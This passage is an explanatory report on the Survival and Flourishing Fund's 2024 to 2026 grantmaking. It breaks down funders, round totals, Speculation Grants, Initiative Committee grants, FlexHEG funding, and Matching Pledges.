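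The table also lists only funded organisations. It shows that an organisation could probably succeed without a Speculation Grant, but not how likely this was. Estimating that would require knowing how many applicants had no Speculation Grant and how many of their applications a recommender read.

### The disputed grant

The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules of government, is the only organisation with public disendorsements in SFF's table. It has two, each marked with an asterisk. Its $119,000 came entirely from the Freedom Track, and it already had a Speculation Grant of $20,000.

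The institute was an obvious candidate for that track, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had made self-governing territories one of its aims. SFF does not name the two objectors or give their reasons, so they may have objected to charter cities in general, this institute, or the use of the money. The cumulative list gives the same $119,000 without the asterisks.

The lack of asterisks on the other grants is weak evidence that recommenders agreed with them. Disendorsement was public, so a recommender who merely thought a project was a waste of money had little reason to disendorse it.

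### Where more money would have gone

SFF's list of further funding opportunities shows how much more organisations would have received in simulations with an extra $5 million and an extra $10 million. Palisade Research, which demonstrates what AI systems can do so that policymakers take the risks seriously, would have received $250,000 in the smaller simulation or $410,000 in the larger one, on top of its $586,000. The Basis Research Institute, which only the Fairness Track had supported, would have received $170,000 or $350,000 on top of its $296,000.

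Most of the list's 54 entries are for organisations that already had a recommendation, and extra money would mainly have increased their grants. At least three organisations on the list are not among the 80 grantees: Niagara University, the Sentience Institute and the University of Louisville Foundation. Each would have received no more than $30,000.

More than half the entries show $0 in the smaller simulation. METR, for example, has $0 from the extra $5 million but $120,000 from the extra $10 million. Some of these organisations may still have received money in the simulation, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund left out amounts below its threshold for the list. The published amounts add up to $2.9 million of the extra $5 million, compared with $8.14 million of the extra $10 million, so much of the missing money probably went to organisations listed at $0.

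## Who paid, and how much money did SFF organise in 2024?

Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of the 2024 general round. SFF expected him to give $19.86 million in connection with it, including about $4.84 million that had already gone out as Speculation Grants. The $19.86 million was roughly half of the $41 million that SFF organised that year. Most of the rest went to organisations and people chosen by a small committee that takes no applications, and a separate round for FlexHEG research came to $4.1 million.

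### The funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's results list Tallinn as the source of all 80 grants. Other donors had contributed alongside him in five of the eight preceding half-yearly rounds. The amounts below are sums of the grants in the fund's cumulative list.

| Round | Funders besides Tallinn | Their grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020-H1 | Jed McCaleb | $250,000 |
| 2020-H2 | Jed McCaleb | $250,000 |
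| 2021-H1 | Jed McCaleb | $243,000 |
| 2021-H2 | Jed McCaleb | $250,000 |
| | Casey and Family Foundation | $500,000 |
| 2022-H1 to 2023-H1 | none | – |
| 2023-H2 | Future of Life Institute | $1.55 million |
| 2024, general round | none | – |
| 2024, FlexHEG round | Future of Life Institute | $1 million |
| | Blake Borgeson | $400,000 |
| 2025 | none | – |
| 2026, Main Round | Dustin Moskovitz | $29 million |

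(In 2020, another $1.3 million came from SFF's own donor-advised fund and a source that the list calls only "SAF".)

McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who co-founded Ripple and Stellar, did not fund the 2024 round, though older descriptions of SFF often name him alongside Tallinn. He gave about $250,000 in each of four consecutive rounds, and his share fell as the rounds grew, from 14% in the first half of 2020 to under 3% in each round of 2021. He last appears in the second round of 2021, when all his money went to a collaboration between BERI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Tallinn gave the same project $248,000.

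The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, had a larger part in the last half-yearly round, 2023-H2. It funded 17% of what SFF's own panel recommended, all of it for four organisations that Tallinn also supported. Half of the institute's money, $769,000, went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which only Tallinn funded in the 2024 general round.

### What the $19.86 million consists of

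The total has three parts:

- $15.02 million that the round recommended and Tallinn had still to pay
- $3.99 million that the round recommended but grantees already had as Speculation Grants
- $0.85 million by which some Speculation Grants exceeded the recommendation

The first two add up to the $19.01 million that the round recommended. In a typical case, the round recommended $383,000 for FAR AI, which already had $20,000. Of that $383,000, $20,000 belongs to the second part and the remaining $363,000 to the first.

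The third part comes from grants such as the $480,000 Speculation Grant to the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University. Of that amount, $32,000 counts as recommended by the round and the other $448,000 as excess.

That one lab accounts for more than half of the gap between what Speculation Grantors approved and what recommenders wanted. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which was approved for $260,000 but recommended for $53,000, accounts for another $207,000. The other five cases total $192,000.

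SFF's two lists have different totals because they treat the excess differently. The results announcement gives the lab's recommendation as $32,000, with the Speculation Grant in brackets, and its rows add up to $19.01 million. The cumulative list shows only the larger figure, $480,000, as it does for the other six grantees, and its rows add up to $19.86 million.

Neither total seems to include Speculation Grants to applicants that the recommenders later rejected, since the seven cases above account for the whole $0.85 million. There were probably some such grants, because the recommenders reviewed more applications than they funded. The Speculation Grants made ahead of this round therefore probably totalled more than $4.84 million.

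### Why the round exceeded its estimate

SFF had estimated that it would distribute $5 million to $15 million. The final figure was $19.86 million, and even the money still to be paid slightly exceeded $15 million. SFF notes the overrun without giving a reason. The only explanation comes from Todd, who says the round grew in response to the gaps left by Good Ventures. This is plausible, but Tallinn made the decision and has not explained it in SFF's announcements.

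The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its three previous rounds also exceeded their estimates, though the second half of 2023 did so only with the Lightspeed grants included. The estimates are therefore better read as cautious planning figures than as limits on what Tallinn was willing to give.

### The FlexHEG round

SFF also ran its FlexHEG round in the second half of 2024. FlexHEGs are chip-level mechanisms meant to verify compliance without exposing private information about what each party is computing. The round was meant to show that this is feasible and to bring the technology closer to use.

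According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the round came to $4.1 million, just above the estimate of $1 million to $4 million. Tallinn gave $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million, and Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Recursion, $0.4 million. Two of the round's four recommenders, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named.

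The funders divided the nine grants by type of recipient. Tallinn supported the four projects run by companies, including $1.09 million for the engineering firm Amodo Design. The Future of Life Institute supported the five projects at universities and non-profits, including $493,000 for the University of Southern California. Borgeson added a smaller amount to every grant. SFF does not explain the split, but it may have been practical, since Tallinn could already pay companies through Survival and Flourishing Corp.

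### The Initiative Committee

The general round and the FlexHEG round both began with a call for applications. The Initiative Committee, which SFF introduced in 2024, instead looks for people and organisations that could advance priorities written by Tallinn and Andrew Critch, and approaches them directly. It may offer money for an organisation's general work or propose a specific project.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the committee as a discussion between Tallinn, SFF's advisers Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. SFF discourages unsolicited proposals and directs people with a project to the S-Process. It provides an email address for messages to the committee, but the address contains the word "unresponsive" and SFF does not promise to read everything sent there.

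Its 28 listed grants for 2024 total $16.61 million, all from Tallinn. The median grant was $400,000, compared with about $144,000 in the general round. The largest by far was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. That is about two and a half times the largest recommendation in the general round.

The committee also gave $1.2 million to an AI safety project at HitRecord (the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company), $1 million to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and $300,000 to the data publisher Our World in Data. It gave another $900,000 to early work on FlexHEGs, bringing SFF's 2024 total for that technology to about $5 million.

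One grant, a $200,000 "unconditional gift", went to Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in the general round's Freedom Track. SFF gives only the year, so the gift could have come before, during or after the round. It was a substantial financial tie to the funder he was advising, though it gave him no obvious reason to prefer one applicant to another.

The committee can act quickly and support people who would never have applied, but outsiders learn much less about its decisions. SFF breaks down the general round's grants by track, while for the committee's grants it publishes only the recipient, the amount and a short statement of purpose, without the votes or the voters' names.

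### What a grantee received in total

Some organisations received money through more than one channel, so the general round's results can be a misleading measure of how much support they had.

| Organisation | General round | Initiative Committee | FlexHEG round | Total for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | $2,767,000 | $2,300,000 | $22,000 | $5,089,000 |
| Mila | – | $4,000,000 | $29,000 | $4,029,000 |
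| Lightcone Infrastructure | $513,500 | $1,920,000 | – | $2,433,500 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $522,000 | $700,000 | – | $1,222,000 |
| Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | $500,000 | – | $1,080,000 |
| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $400,000 | – | $613,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $300,000 | – | $442,000 |

Lightcone Infrastructure shows the difference most clearly. In the general round it ranked behind several organisations of similar size, with $513,500. The committee gave it $1.72 million for general support and $200,000 for FlexHEG prototypes, so the round accounted for only about a fifth of what it received through SFF that year. (The committee's money went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which received it on Lightcone's behalf, so a search by receiving charity would miss the connection.)

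The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund were the largest beneficiaries of the general round. Across all three channels, they received about $5.1 million, or about an eighth of the money SFF organised in 2024. The committee's share included $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls.

This overlap also makes a small recommendation harder to interpret. If recommenders knew that the committee was supporting an organisation, they had good reason to value further money for it less. SFF does not say how much recommenders knew about the committee's grants, or which of those grants came before the end of the round.

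### Yearly totals

The three channels add up to $40.6 million: $19.86 million from the general round, $4.1 million from the FlexHEG round and $16.61 million from the Initiative Committee. This matches SFF's rounded figure of $41 million for 2024. Tallinn provided about 97% of the total.

That figure comes from a chart on SFF's home page. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* includes a copy of the chart from February 2026. The chart shows a total of about $152 million for 2019 to 2025. The table compares the chart's yearly figures with SFF's announced round totals.

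| Year | Announced rounds ($ million) | SFF's total for the year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 2020 | 5.45 | 5 |
| 2021 | 19.37 | 20 |
| 2022 | 18.06 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42.29 | 33 |
| 2024 | 23.96 | 41 |
| 2025 | 34.92 | 35 |

The two columns measure different things, and their figures differ widely in some years. Excluding the Lightspeed grants, the announced rounds for 2023 total $32.67 million, in line with the chart. The Initiative Committee accounts for the difference in 2024. The gap of about $2 million in 2022 has no similar explanation, though some recommended grants may have fallen through.

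By the yearly figures, 2024 was SFF's largest year up to that point, about a quarter larger than 2023. The growth came from the new committee and, to a lesser extent, from FlexHEGs. The money available through the general rounds fell about 40%, from $32.67 million to $19.86 million, so organisations that depended on an open call and did not work on chips were competing for less money than the year before.

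In 2025, by contrast, the yearly total fell to $35 million, while the general round grew by three-quarters and made up nearly all of it. SFF's list includes no Initiative Committee grants for 2025. Either the committee made few or none, or SFF has not yet added them.

### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

Recommendations in the 2025 round totalled $34.33 million, again well above the estimate, which was $10 million to $20 million. Tallinn was again the only funder. Speculation Grants in excess of recommendations brought the expected total to $34.92 million.

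Some of this money took the form of Matching Pledges, so grantees were not certain to receive all of it. How much an organisation has to raise elsewhere depends on the rate at which the funder matches donations. To collect a full $300,000 pledge, it has to raise $300,000 at a rate of 1x, $100,000 at 3x, or $600,000 at 0.5x.

Applicants could choose to receive some or all of their funding this way. SFF hoped that the pledges would encourage other donors and make grantees less dependent on the S-Process. To reward applicants who accepted the condition, the software raised their evaluations to reflect the outside money they would have to bring in. If outside donors would have given anyway, or moved their money from similar organisations, this adjustment overstates how much the pledge adds to the field.

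Matching Pledges made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations. The entire $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, was conditional. The unconditional part of the round was $24.62 million, 30% more than the $19.01 million recommended in 2024. Including the Matching Pledges in the comparison would suggest an increase of 81%.

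The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects its 2026 Main Round to distribute $63.64 million, more than it had organised in any previous full year and more than twice the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. This total excludes the year's three smaller themed rounds.

Nearly all of the growth came from a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz. Based on SFF's cumulative list, Moskovitz accounts for about $29 million and Tallinn for about $34.1 million, including $9 million in Matching Pledges. Tallinn's total was almost the same as in 2025. SFF's call for applications named only Tallinn as the funder, so Moskovitz probably joined too late for the estimate to include his money.

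Moskovitz co-founded Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. SFF does not say whether he joined to fill the gaps the foundation had left. All 70 of his grants went to projects that Tallinn also supported, though the two often gave very different amounts. His largest grant was $3.01 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, to which Tallinn gave $178,000 and pledged up to $493,000 more in matching funds.
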